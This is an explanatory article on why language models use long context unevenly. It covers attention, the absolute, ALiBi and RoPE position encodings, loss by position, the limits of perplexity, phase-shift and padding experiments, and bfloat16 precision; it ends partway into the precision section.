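# How Language Models Use Long Context Unevenly, and Why Output Can Worsen Far from the Start

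## How a transformer represents position, and what can degrade

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Most are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Their input limits have grown greatly. *The Case for Translation-Invariant Self-Attention in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Wennberg and Henter, 2021) gave 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) as the typical limit for the BERT family of models. By November 2026, all four of the latest Claude models in Anthropic's *Models overview* accepted a million tokens.

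Even when a long prompt fits in a language model's context window, the model often makes less use of facts in the middle than of facts at either end. Accuracy also tends to fall as a prompt grows, and a model's own writing can deteriorate as it gets longer. Users tend to describe all of these problems as the model getting worse further in, but the causes differ, and some have opposing effects. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how a transformer uses earlier text and represents its order.

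### Tokens, loss and the context window

A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes. It is usually estimated at three quarters of an English word, but the figure depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), an Anthropic model specification page, lists a million tokens as about 555,000 words with the company's current tokenizer, compared with about 750,000 for its older models. A context window with the same number of tokens therefore holds about a quarter less English text than before.

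A language model predicts the next token by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. A program then picks one, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in *Speech and Language Processing* that the model therefore conditions on its own earlier output as well as on the prompt. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once. In *Context windows*, Anthropic counts the response towards this limit and warns developers that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, an effect it calls context rot.

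Loss measures how bad a prediction was. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, and about 1.39 if it was a quarter. Researchers average this over many tokens and often report perplexity, which is the exponential of the average. An average loss of 1.39 gives a perplexity of 4, equivalent to choosing at random among four equally likely tokens. In *Rotary Embeddings*, a 2021 post by the open-source research group EleutherAI, two small models that differ only in how they encode position reach losses of 2.809 and 2.759, or perplexities of 16.59 and 15.78.

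Loss is easy to measure at every position in a text, but an average can hide the failures users care about. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a fact from much earlier in the text, and the loss on that token rises by 5, which cuts its probability to less than a hundredth of what it was. The average loss rises by only 0.005, a tenth of the gap between EleutherAI's two models. Average loss can therefore stay flat or fall deep into a document while the model's answers to questions about the document get worse, so studies reporting these two results need not contradict each other.

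### How a token draws on earlier tokens

The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, which a stack of layers revises in turn. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the transformer chapter of the same textbook, mention stacks of 12 to 96 layers or more. Tokens exchange information only in the attention part of each layer, and the rest of the layer processes each token separately.

For attention, the model multiplies each token's vector by three trained matrices and so obtains three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. Take the token now being processed, number *i*, and some earlier token, number *j*. The model compares the query of *i* with the key of *j* by a dot product (multiply the entries pairwise and add up the results), and divides by the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in a key:

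$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

A function called softmax then turns the scores for all permitted tokens into positive shares that sum to one. These shares are the attention weights. The output for token *i* is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

If attention covers only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. A layer runs several of these computations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own matrices. The original transformer had eight heads per layer, each with 64-entry keys.

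Lee (2025) stresses in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* that softmax gives every permitted token a nonzero weight, however long the text. Every extra token therefore takes some of the weight. If one relevant token is among 999 others that all have the same lower score, its score must be 6.9 higher than theirs for it to get half the weight. With 9,999 others the lead must be 9.2, and with 999,999 it must be 13.8. The required lead grows slowly, and a trained head may well produce it, so length by itself does not make retrieval impossible. But greater length does leave less margin for error when irrelevant tokens have keys that happen to match the query well.

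The sums above run only over tokens up to *i*, and this restriction is the causal mask. In practice, the model sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. Without the mask, a model in training could see the token it has to predict. The mask also lets earlier tokens contribute to more outputs than later ones. In a text of 10,000 tokens, the first token can contribute to all 10,000 outputs of a layer, while token 9,990 can contribute to only eleven. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, give the average amount of context behind a prediction as (L + 1)/2 for a text of L tokens, which is about 5,000 here. The average loss over a document therefore combines predictions made with almost no context and predictions made with nearly the whole text.

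Attention does not replace a token's vector. The layer adds its output to the vector that came in, so that in simplified form

$$x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i + o_i$$

This bypass is the residual connection. In Lee's account, it slows the blurring caused by repeated averaging, because each round of mixing reinforces a token with its own earlier representation. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) derives a pull towards recent tokens from the residual connection and from positional encodings that favour nearby tokens, and a pull towards early tokens from the causal mask.

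### Three ways to encode order

The attention formula does not take token order into account. Shuffling the tokens before token *i* does not change the scores the first layer computes for them or the resulting weighted sum. Deeper layers can recover some order through the causal mask, because each token cannot attend to later ones, but most models also use an explicit positional encoding.

The oldest of the three schemes here is the learned absolute position embedding. The model keeps one trained vector for each position index and adds it to the word's own vector before the first layer:

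$$x_i = w_i + p_i$$

GPT-3 added a position vector to each word vector, as Press and colleagues note. Wennberg and Henter expand the query-key product of these sums into four terms: word with word, word with position, position with word, and position with position. The last three don't have to depend on how far apart the two tokens are, so a model can treat the same pair of words differently at tokens 50 and 60 than at 450 and 460.

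Training pushes position vectors towards representing the same separation consistently across positions. Wennberg and Henter computed the inner product of every pair of position vectors in several published models and checked how far it depended only on the difference between their indices. This dependence was clearer in the newer and better models, and in versions of ALBERT trained for longer. It remained approximate, though, and these were BERT-type models, which read in both directions and have no causal mask.

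Another weakness of learned embeddings is that each position's vector improves only when training texts reach that position. BERT's developers trained it on shorter excerpts first and longer ones later, and Wennberg and Henter saw signs of undertraining in its vectors beyond position 128. Positions past the training length have no vector.

Press and colleagues proposed ALiBi (attention with linear biases), which drops position vectors and subtracts a penalty from the score in proportion to distance:

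$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} - m\,(i-j)$$

The slope *m* is a fixed number that differs from head to head. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. In the steepest head, a token 10 places back loses 5 points of score, which cuts its weight to under 1% of what an equally good match at distance zero would get. In the shallowest head, a token 1,000 places back loses 3.9 points and keeps about 2% of that weight. Some heads therefore hardly reach beyond the current sentence, while others cover a few pages. This preference for recent text is deliberate. Press and colleagues also tried learned slopes, but these did not generalize well to longer texts.

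*RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the third scheme, rotary position embedding (RoPE). It rotates queries and keys by an angle proportional to the position index, rather than adding to the word vector or subtracting from the score. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes RoPE as a core component of modern transformers.

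Two dimensions are enough to see what this achieves. Let the query be an arrow in the plane with length |q| and direction α, and the key an arrow with length |k| and direction β. RoPE turns the query at position *i* by the angle iθ and the key at position *j* by jθ, where θ is a fixed angle per token. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them, so, leaving out the division by the square root of $d_k$, the score becomes

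$$|q|\,|k|\cos\big(\alpha - \beta + (i-j)\,\theta\big)$$

The dot product depends on *i* and *j* only through their difference. For example, suppose the query and key both start as (1, 0) and θ is 0.1 radians. At positions 5 and 2, the query becomes (0.8776, 0.4794) and the key becomes (0.9801, 0.1987). Their dot product is 0.955, the cosine of 0.3. At positions 1,005 and 1,002, both vectors have changed direction, to (0.9995, −0.0310) and (0.9457, −0.3250), but their dot product is still 0.955.

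A real head splits its queries and keys into many such pairs of dimensions and gives each pair its own θ. In EleutherAI's published code, with keys of 64 entries, the fastest pair completes a turn about every 6 tokens and the slowest about every 47,000. *Dynamic Positional Attention Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that different dimensions respond to distance on different scales. Over a training text of 4,000 tokens, the slowest pair covers less than a tenth of a turn, so longer texts produce combinations of angles that did not occur in training. Developers therefore rescale the rotations when they extend a context window.

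According to Su and colleagues, RoPE weakens the link between tokens as the distance between them grows. This decay is a tendency of the many pairs of dimensions combined, and it is much looser than ALiBi's penalty. A single pair with θ = 0.1 instead goes from full match at distance 0 to full opposition at about 31 and back to full match at about 63.

A model with RoPE or ALiBi can be sensitive to the position index, even though the score formulas do not depend on it. In an ordinary text, a token at index 9,000 has 8,999 earlier tokens competing for attention weight, compared with nine for a token at index 10. The first token, which often receives a large weight whatever its content, is also much further from the token at index 9,000.

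### Five quantities under one word

"Position" can mean at least five things. For example, a 10,000-token prompt might contain a company's board minutes followed by a question about the rent for a warehouse. The answer is a single-token figure with a position index of 4,000. Its distance from the last token of the question is 6,000 tokens, and its depth in the prompt is 40%. The total length is 10,000 tokens, and the share of the context that the model wrote itself is zero.

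In a prompt of this ordinary shape, any two of the first four quantities determine the others, because distance is length minus index and depth is index divided by length. Moving the figure to token 8,000 changes its index, distance and depth together, so a change in accuracy cannot by itself show which of them mattered. Separating their effects requires either a less natural prompt, with further minutes after the question, or position indices that start from a number other than 1. RoPE allows any starting number, even a negative one, because position enters the score only through differences between indices.

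| Change to the prompt | Index | Distance | Depth | Length | Self-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 | 6,000 | 40% | 10,000 | 0% |
| Number the tokens from 5,001 | **9,000** | 6,000 | 40% | 10,000 | 0% |
| Move the question forward so that it ends at token 7,000 | 4,000 | **3,000** | 40% | 10,000 | 0% |
| Move figure and question 2,000 tokens forward, number from 2,001 | 4,000 | 6,000 | **20%** | 10,000 | 0% |
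| Add 4,000 tokens before the figure and 6,000 after the question, number from −3,999 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 40% | **20,000** | 0% |
| Replace 2,000 tokens of minutes with text the model wrote earlier | 4,000 | 6,000 | 40% | 10,000 | **20%** |

Even these changes don't fully isolate a single factor. When the question ends at token 7,000, its tokens attend to the figure 3,000 places back, but the model starts its answer after token 10,000. From there it has to attend either to the figure itself, 6,000 places back, or to the question's tokens, 3,000 places back, which may already contain the relevant information from the figure. Replacing minutes with the model's own text changes the style and perhaps the accuracy of the context, as well as its authorship.

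Each experiment in the following sections is designed to vary one or two of the five quantities, but if another changes with them, the result has more than one possible explanation. In ordinary use, four of them change together as the model writes. After the model has written 1,000 tokens in reply to the original prompt, the figure is still at index 4,000, but it is 7,000 tokens behind the newest token, its depth has fallen to 36%, the total length is 11,000 tokens, and the model has written 9% of its own context. If the reply has begun to go wrong by then, any of those four changes could be the reason, or the later part of the task may be harder.

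## Whether prediction improves or worsens further into a document

On ordinary text within the training length, a language model usually predicts later tokens better than earlier ones. At token 10 of the board minutes in the earlier example, it has very little context. By token 5,000, the context contains the directors' names, the business under discussion and the secretary's usual phrasing, which make many of the next words easier to predict.

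### How loss changes with position

Part of the reason is mathematical. The entropy of the next token, given a certain amount of preceding text, is the lowest average loss any predictor could reach with that text. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) points out that this entropy cannot increase as the amount of text grows. An ideal predictor could always ignore the extra tokens. A real transformer's loss can rise, since softmax gives every token some weight, but measured losses usually fall with more text too.

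Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with a context of 1,024 tokens and measured the test loss at each position. For a model of fixed size, the loss fell roughly as a power law, so each doubling of the position cut it by about the same percentage. The loss fell by about the same percentage between tokens 500 and 1,000 as between tokens 10 and 20, but over fifty times as many tokens. They also trained models with a context of only 8 tokens, and even modestly sized ones could predict the earliest tokens better than the largest 1,024-token models, because all their capacity went into predicting those tokens.

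The shape of the curve also depends on the data. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reports that loss by position follows a power law plus a constant for language and for video frames, but not for images, where loss was highest on the first pixels and near the centre. Documents can also have regions that are hard to predict, such as a list of references at the end. In that case, a plot of loss against position reflects both how well the model uses context and how difficult the text is at each point.

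One way round this is to shift each test text by a random amount, wrapping the end round to the start, so that all positions are about equally hard on average. *Forgetting Transformer* (2025) uses a dataset prepared this way and explains that if the loss is lower at token 100 than at token 90, the ten most distant tokens must have helped. If the two losses are equal, those ten tokens contributed nothing, either because they held nothing useful or because the model could not use what they held. *Test-Time Training Done Right* (2025) takes a plateau to suggest that the model makes limited use of context, but this is a fair criticism only if the text contained more useful information.

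### How far back the useful text lies

A more direct test is to remove or scramble the distant text and measure the loss again. Khandelwal, He and colleagues did this in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018) with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads tokens one at a time and carries a fixed-size memory forward. With only the latest 150 tokens of Wall Street Journal articles, or 250 of Wikipedia, the model's perplexity was just 1% higher than with all the preceding text.

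The researchers then kept the context length fixed and changed the word order. Shuffling or reversing all the words more than 50 tokens back had no effect on the loss, but replacing them with random text raised it. The LSTM apparently kept a rough record of which distant words had occurred, but not their order. The model had never trained on scrambled text, which could itself have raised the loss, so the measured increase is an upper limit on the harm from losing word order. This makes it more convincing that shuffling words beyond 50 tokens did no harm.

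Dropping nouns, verbs and other content words more than 20 tokens before the predicted word hurt prediction noticeably, while dropping function words such as "the" and "of" at that distance did not. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) found a similar split in four transformers, the largest being Llama-3-8B, though mainly in contexts of only ten words. Function words had more of their influence close to the predicted word, and content words had more of theirs at the start of the window.

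Sun, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?*, found that transformers that accept 8,192 tokens also make little use of distant text, so an LSTM's fixed-size memory may not fully explain its short reach. Their main model, the Routing Transformer, held the best score at the time on PG-19, a collection of books published before 1919. They measured perplexity on tokens near the end of each input and varied the amount of text before them. Perplexity stopped improving once the model had about 2,000 tokens of preceding text. Shuffling up to 6,000 of the more distant tokens, or replacing them with text from another book, hardly changed perplexity as long as the nearest 2,000 stayed intact.

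Distant context helped the model predict some tokens. For words that had last occurred more than 2,000 tokens back, perplexity kept falling up to 8,000 tokens of context. The model also used earlier chapter headings to number later ones. When the team changed the heading "Chapter IV" to "Chapter V", the loss on the "V" of the next heading, 2,300 tokens later, rose by more than 10. But when the team pasted an exact copy of a longer target passage into the earlier text, the model predicted the passage very well only if the copy was nearby. A copy within 512 tokens helped, and one more than 2,000 tokens away gave no benefit.

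These results are limited evidence about transformers in general because they depend partly on the model and the books tested. In the Routing Transformer, only the top two of 22 layers could pick out distant tokens by their content, and the rest attended to a local window. Sun and colleagues classed 31 of the 49 books as discontinuous, a group that includes magazines and story collections, where distant pages have little bearing on the next sentence. On novels and other continuous books, perplexity kept improving up to about 5,000 tokens.

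Later models gain over much longer ranges, but slowly. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?*, tested three open models with windows of 100,000 tokens or more on six long books. These are their figures for one of them, Yi-6B-200K:

| Context available (tokens) | Mean loss | Tokens that improve when context doubles | Tokens that worsen when context doubles |
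|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2.105 | 52.6% | 43.7% |
| 4,000 | 2.078 | 52.0% | 43.8% |
| 8,000 | 2.055 | 49.2% | 41.8% |
| 16,000 | 2.037 | 45.8% | 39.8% |
| 32,000 | 2.024 | 39.8% | 35.4% |
| 64,000 | 2.015 | – | – |

With 32 times as much context, the mean loss falls by 0.09, which takes perplexity from 8.2 to 7.5. The last doubling adds 32,000 tokens and accounts for only 0.009 of that drop. Hu and colleagues conclude that a large share of tokens benefit from distant text. But predictions get worse for nearly as many, and the team also found that longer input makes the model more confident whether or not its top guess is right. Some of the gain may therefore come from sharper probabilities rather than from information in the distant text.

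In theory, longer context should bring only small average gains for many kinds of text. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) cites a proof by Sharan and colleagues (2018) that if a sequence's past carries only a bounded amount of information about its future, ever longer context can improve prediction only marginally on average.

### How a better average can hide a failure

A rare failure barely moves the average loss, as in the earlier example of one token in a thousand, and small gains elsewhere can outweigh it altogether. Suppose that 1% of the tokens in a long document depend on something far back, such as the name of a minor character. Late in the document the model often fails to find the name, and the loss on these tokens is 2.1, compared with 0.1 early on. Meanwhile the model has picked up the author's style, and the loss on the other 99% has fallen from 2.00 to 1.97. The averages are

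$$\text{early: } 0.99 \times 2.00 + 0.01 \times 0.1 = 1.981$$

$$\text{late: } 0.99 \times 1.97 + 0.01 \times 2.1 = 1.971$$

Perplexity has improved from 7.25 to 7.18, even though the probability of the right name has dropped from 90% to 12%. An improvement of just over 0.02 on the ordinary tokens is enough to offset that drop, and Yi's average gain from longer context was more than four times as large.

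On short texts, models with lower perplexity reliably do better at tasks. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that this correlation is much weaker on long texts, and *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found no correlation.

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, traced the mismatch between perplexity and accuracy to averaging over all tokens. They used the LongEval test, where a model must repeat a number from a named line earlier in the prompt. In two models, on prompts of 2,000 to 28,000 tokens, perplexity on the number tracked accuracy closely. Perplexity on the rest of the answer, which mostly repeats the wording of the question, was almost unrelated to accuracy.

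Ordinary documents do not come with the important tokens marked, so Fang and colleagues devised a way to find them. A reference model predicts each token twice, once from all the preceding text and once from only the most recent part:

$$\Delta_t = \log P(x_t \mid \text{all preceding text}) - \log P(x_t \mid \text{recent text only})$$

A token counts as a key token if this difference is large and the reference model predicts the token well from the full text. LongPPL is the tested model's perplexity on the key tokens alone. Across a range of models, LongPPL had a correlation of −0.96 with scores on LongBench, a set of long-document tasks, so models with lower LongPPL tended to score higher. Ordinary perplexity on the same texts had almost no correlation with LongBench scores.

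Key tokens are rare. In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for them in 10,000 government reports of about 32,000 tokens each. They set the recent part at 4,096 tokens and required a difference above 2, meaning the distant text makes the token more than seven times as likely. Only 1.42% of tokens were key. The median report had 330 key tokens, while one had 7,127. Another 25.20% of tokens were ones that the reference model predicted well but did better on without the distant text.

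LongPPL misses the hardest uses of distant text because it depends on a reference model to identify key tokens. If that model cannot connect a token to its source thousands of tokens back, the token does not count as key. A training experiment also suggests that key tokens have more to do with looking things up than with other uses of a long document. In *Which Long Documents Matter?*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) continued training a 3-billion-parameter model on documents dense in key tokens. Its recall score at 128,000 tokens was 83.5, compared with 62.8 after training on randomly chosen long documents. Choosing documents by ordinary perplexity did no better than choosing at random. But tasks that involve tracking variables or aggregating information showed no consistent gain.

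Standard training also weights all tokens equally. Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025) suggest in *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* that this could be one reason models still struggle with long contexts.

Average loss can mislead even when researchers break it down by position. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) presents a model that continues to train on a document while reading it. In runs with contexts of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the model had lower loss at every position than a transformer with full attention. Yet full attention did far better in a separate comparison at lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, especially on the longer inputs. Each point on a loss curve is an average over many tokens, most of which can be predicted without the distant text.

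*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a transformer copies some endless string of zeros and ones with complete confidence, however much of it the prompt contains, it will copy some other strings wrongly, and its average loss on these will approach zero as they get longer. The proof covers most common position encodings, including RoPE. It relies on the fact that changing one token in a very long input barely changes the model's output. For example, a model that confidently copies strings of zeros will also write a 0 at the end when given thousands of zeros followed by a single 1, and this one error hardly affects the average over thousands of confident correct predictions. In tests on Google's Gemma 3 4B, the probability of copying such a string correctly collapsed as the strings grew, although the results were noisy.

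### When loss rises with position

Average loss sometimes rises further into a text. The rise is largest when the text is too long for the model to handle, and *Giraffe* (2023) found that perplexity rises sharply in this case. Within the range a model could handle, perplexity was less sensitive than a retrieval task to failures in using context.

Loss can also rise within the permitted length if the attention method is poor at finding distant text. Models with sparse attention save computation by using only selected blocks of earlier text for each token. *COBS* (2026) introduces one such method and plots loss by position up to 32,000 tokens. At late positions, loss rose with weaker selection methods but stayed flat with the new one. The new method also had a lower average loss than full attention (1.633 against 1.727), but the paper calls the average weak evidence because good prediction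 from nearby text can hide poor prediction at late positions.

The Routing Transformer had a similar fault. As Sun and colleagues gave it longer inputs, perplexity on roughly the last 20 tokens tended to rise, and the effect disappeared when they replaced the content-based attention heads with local ones. They excluded these tokens from their other measurements but still found a smaller rise on infrequent tokens, where perplexity fell from about 1,200 with 2,000 tokens of context to 1,180 with 5,000, then returned to 1,200 as the context grew further. Infrequent tokens made up only 9% of the sample, and overall perplexity stayed flat.

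## The same sentence at a later position: the phase-shift experiments

In an ordinary document, a token with a high position index also has a lot of text before it, so a plot of loss by position can't isolate the effect of the index. Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022) isolated it in *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* by giving language models short texts with nothing before them, but numbering the tokens as if the text began further into the context window. In the board minutes example, this would mean numbering the tokens from 5,001 and changing nothing else.

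### How a phase shift works

The researchers call this change a phase shift. Under a phase shift of *k*, a model with learned absolute position embeddings adds the vector for position *i* + *k* to the *i*-th token:

$$x_i = w_i + p_{i+k}$$

A shift of *k* = 100 moves a five-token sentence from positions 1–5 to positions 101–105. The words, their order and the distances between them stay the same. A model that had learned to use only distances would process the sentence the same way at every *k*.

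Sinha and colleagues tested eleven public models from four families, all with learned absolute embeddings. RoBERTa predicts missing words from the text on both sides, and BART reconstructs damaged text. GPT-2 and OPT predict the next token. The OPT models ranged from 125 million to 30 billion parameters.

All the models did poorly on a shifted sentence with nothing before it. Scores improved when the researchers put a start token at the first position, and improved again when they also added a separator token before the sentence. They attribute this to training, in which developers usually pack many sentences into one window with separators between them, so a sentence that begins at position 300 normally follows a separator. The extra tokens sometimes helped GPT-2 too, although they say its training did not mark sentence starts this way.

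All the reported results include both tokens, so the losses occurred despite this help. But because the start token stays at the first position, its numbered distance from the sentence grows with *k*. The test therefore changes this distance as well as the index.

### What the shift did to accuracy

The first test used BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of English sentences in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. A model scores a point when it assigns lower perplexity to the grammatical one. RoBERTa's scores stayed fairly stable, though its short window limited the test to shifts of up to 300. The other models' scores fell sharply, and the next-token predictors did worst. Sinha and colleagues also recorded which shift gave each sentence its lowest perplexity. For GPT-2, it was *k* = 0 for more than 70% of sentences.

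They then ran the OPT models on six tasks: cause and effect (COPA), everyday physical knowledge (PIQA), ambiguous pronouns (WinoGrande), school science (ARC Easy), paraphrases (MRPC) and whether one text implies another (RTE). Accuracy fell on most tasks when the prompt didn't begin at the usual position. The drop was steepest when the prompt contained only the question. With five worked examples in front, the drops ranged from 2% to 40%. Accuracy was fairly stable only on MRPC.

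Larger OPT models lost more accuracy. Sinha and colleagues suggest that position embeddings may need more data or training as a model grows. Another possible reason is that the smallest models were already close to guessing on some tasks and had less to lose.

Many prompts got their best accuracy at a non-zero shift, so accuracy varied erratically rather than falling steadily at later positions. Some of these results are probably luck, since there were several non-zero shifts to choose from and COPA, for example, had only 100 test questions.

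In the last experiment, the team fine-tuned models of under a billion parameters on three small tasks, MRPC, RTE and CoLA (a test of grammatical judgement). They trained a version of each model at each shift (0, 100, 200 and 300) and tested every version at all four. Models did worse when the test shift differed from the training shift, perhaps because fine-tuning had tied the task to particular positions. But models trained and tested at the same non-zero shift also did worse than models trained and tested at zero, so part of the weakness probably came from the original training.

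### Why nothing holds the score constant

The cause lies in the attention score. Leaving out the division by the square root of $d_k$, the score between tokens *a* and *b* is $x_a^\top M x_b$, where *M* combines the query and key matrices. A shift leaves the word-with-word part of this score alone and changes the rest by

$$w_a^\top M (p_{b+k} - p_b) + (p_{a+k} - p_a)^\top M w_b + p_{a+k}^\top M p_{b+k} - p_a^\top M p_b$$

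Each position has its own trained vector, so nothing in the design makes this sum zero. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* that the sum is nonzero for almost all parameter values. But training does not pick parameter values at random, and a trained model could in principle come close enough to invariance that the remaining difference would not matter. Wennberg and Henter found that in ALBERT's first layer, the average effect of the position vectors on attention depended mainly on the distance between positions.

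In practice, the predictions of GPT-2 and the similar GPT-Neo changed when Zhang and colleagues shifted every token by 16, 64 or 256 positions. They left no start token behind, so the side effect in the earlier set-up cannot explain their result. The largest change in a first-layer score was between 42% and 119% of the largest score. The top prediction changed at 14% to 87% of positions, and the average loss rose by between 0.20 and 6.77, which multiplies perplexity by between 1.2 and about 870. The test texts were Python code, strings of brackets and worked number puzzles, so the figures for ordinary prose could differ.

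Small shifts can be harmless. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) moved three short phrases, such as "The capital of France is", by up to 10 positions. GPT-2's top prediction stayed the same under moderate shifts.

In GPT-2's training, a token at position 500 normally had hundreds of tokens before it. The phase-shift test combines a high position index with almost no earlier text, which training rarely or never did. Sinha and colleagues suspect that a mismatch of this kind causes the poor results of next-token predictors. The experiments show that these models had not learned to treat position as purely relative, but they don't show that quality declines later in an ordinary document.

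### Random offsets in training

Kiyono, Kobayashi and colleagues (2021) had already described a remedy in *SHAPE*, where they trained translation models with randomly shifted positions. Each time a sequence came up in training, they drew a random offset, a whole number between 0 and 500, and added it to all the position indices. A word therefore appeared at many different positions during training, and only the distances between words stayed reliable. At test time the offset was zero.

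To check the effect, they joined ten English sentences into one input, then moved the first sentence to the end. They scored the German translation of that sentence in both positions by BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. The ordinary model's score fell from 28.81 to 20.74, and that of the model trained with offsets fell from 28.51 to 27.06. Moving a sentence also changes its neighbours, so this test is not a pure phase shift. But in a direct comparison, the internal vectors of the model trained with offsets were almost identical at offsets of 0, 100, 250 and 500, which agrees with the translation result.

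On normal test data the two models scored about the same. After training on sentences of at most 50 tokens, the model with offsets did better on the standard test set, which included longer sentences (29.80 against 29.22). It also did better on the ten-sentence inputs (39.09 against 38.23), with the largest gains on rare words, which appear at only a few positions in an ordinary model's training. The method added almost no computing time.

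Kiyono and colleagues used the original transformer's position vectors, which a fixed sine and cosine formula can produce for any index. Learned embeddings are harder to shift. *SeqPE* (2025) calls training on shifted positions infeasible for most of them because they are stored as lookup tables. The paper proposes an encoding that allows such training, and its developers shifted the starting position for about 10% of their data.

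### What survives under RoPE

The failure should disappear with RoPE. Adding the same number to the positions of the query and key leaves their dot product unchanged, as in the earlier example with positions 5 and 2. RoPE also adds nothing to the token vectors. The first layer therefore computes the same scores from the same input and passes the same output to the second layer. The same is true of every later layer, so the final prediction doesn't change. This argument also holds for ALiBi.

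Zhang and colleagues tested this on 33 public models with 3,000 questions each. The tasks included copying words, adding small numbers and looking up values in a list. They shifted the indices in ways that occur when software runs a model, such as through padding or reuse of stored text. In 32-bit arithmetic, the RoPE and ALiBi models changed 40 of 948,000 answers. At a shift of 256 positions, the models with learned embeddings changed 70% to 100% of theirs. This is how accuracy changed, in percentage points:

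| Position encoding | Models | Same shift for all tokens, 32-bit | Gap between stored text and the rest, 32-bit | Same shift for all tokens, 16-bit (bfloat16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute | 12 | 13 to 52 lost at a shift of 256 | Answers change | Losses remain |
| RoPE | 16 | At most 0.03 | Significant change in 63 of 64 tests | At most 2.2, leaving out one very weak model |
| ALiBi | 5 | At most 0.03 | Significant change in 19 of 20 tests | 0.7 to 3.3 lost at 256, 28 to 36 at 1,024 |

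Marro and colleagues likewise found that shifts of up to 10 positions had a negligible effect on Llama, Gemma, Phi-3 and Mistral models.

The column on gaps comes from a control experiment in which Zhang and colleagues left the first part of the prompt at its original positions and moved the rest further along, widening the distance between them. A gap of only 64 positions changed accuracy by up to 44 points. RoPE protects a model when all positions shift by the same amount, but not when there is a numbering error in the middle of a prompt. Masked filler between the evidence and the question leaves the same kind of gap.

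Shift invariance does not protect a model against longer inputs either. In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026), small models learned a task in which the answer lies a fixed number of places back. At positions outside the range seen in training, models with learned absolute embeddings reached about 7% accuracy, where guessing gives 5%. Accuracy with RoPE fell from 100% to 83% as the input grew from 12 to 48 tokens, even though the strongest match stayed at the correct distance in every run. Competition for attention weight from the additional tokens would explain such a drop.

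### Padding as an accidental phase shift

Software that runs a model often processes several texts at once in a rectangular table, and fills out the shorter ones with padding tokens. If the padding goes on the left and the program takes each token's position from its column, more padding moves the text to later positions. A 20-token review occupies columns 44 to 63 of a table 64 columns wide, but columns 108 to 127 of a table 128 columns wide.

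Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, measured how often changing the padded width changes the labels that text classifiers assign, such as "positive" or "negative". It changed 20.1% of the labels from left-padded GPT-2 classifiers trained from scratch, and 40% of those from fine-tuned versions of the public GPT-2 models. None of the 29,463 labels from left-padded Qwen3, which uses RoPE, changed. The labels from right-padded BERT classifiers didn't change either, because padding on the right does not move the real tokens.

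Padding sometimes changed a classifier's decision even when the classifier was highly confident. Where its top score was well ahead of the next one, padding changed 51 of 46,006 decisions between two labels and 312 of 74,745 decisions among more than two. Lower numerical precision changed none at that margin.

The fix is to number only the real tokens, but the same rule has to apply during training. Kasa and colleagues lost up to 9.88 percentage points of accuracy when they applied it only after training. In a test on the fine-tuned GPT-2 models, applying the fix after training almost eliminated changes due to padding, but five of the fifteen models then gave every text the same label. A check that only counts changed labels would have passed those five models, even though they were useless.

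Kasa and colleagues prove that padding has no effect in exact arithmetic if the position method is shift-invariant, the mask excludes padding from every attention step, the program reads the answer from the same real token, and any stored text uses the same numbering as the new text. RoPE satisfies only the first condition, so a faulty mask can still make a RoPE model's answers depend on padding.

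### Low-precision arithmetic

The cancellation in RoPE also assumes exact arithmetic. Developers often use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that saves memory but keeps only eight significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 256, but between 262,144 and 524,288 it can represent only multiples of 2,048, so about 2,000 neighbouring tokens can end up with the same position.

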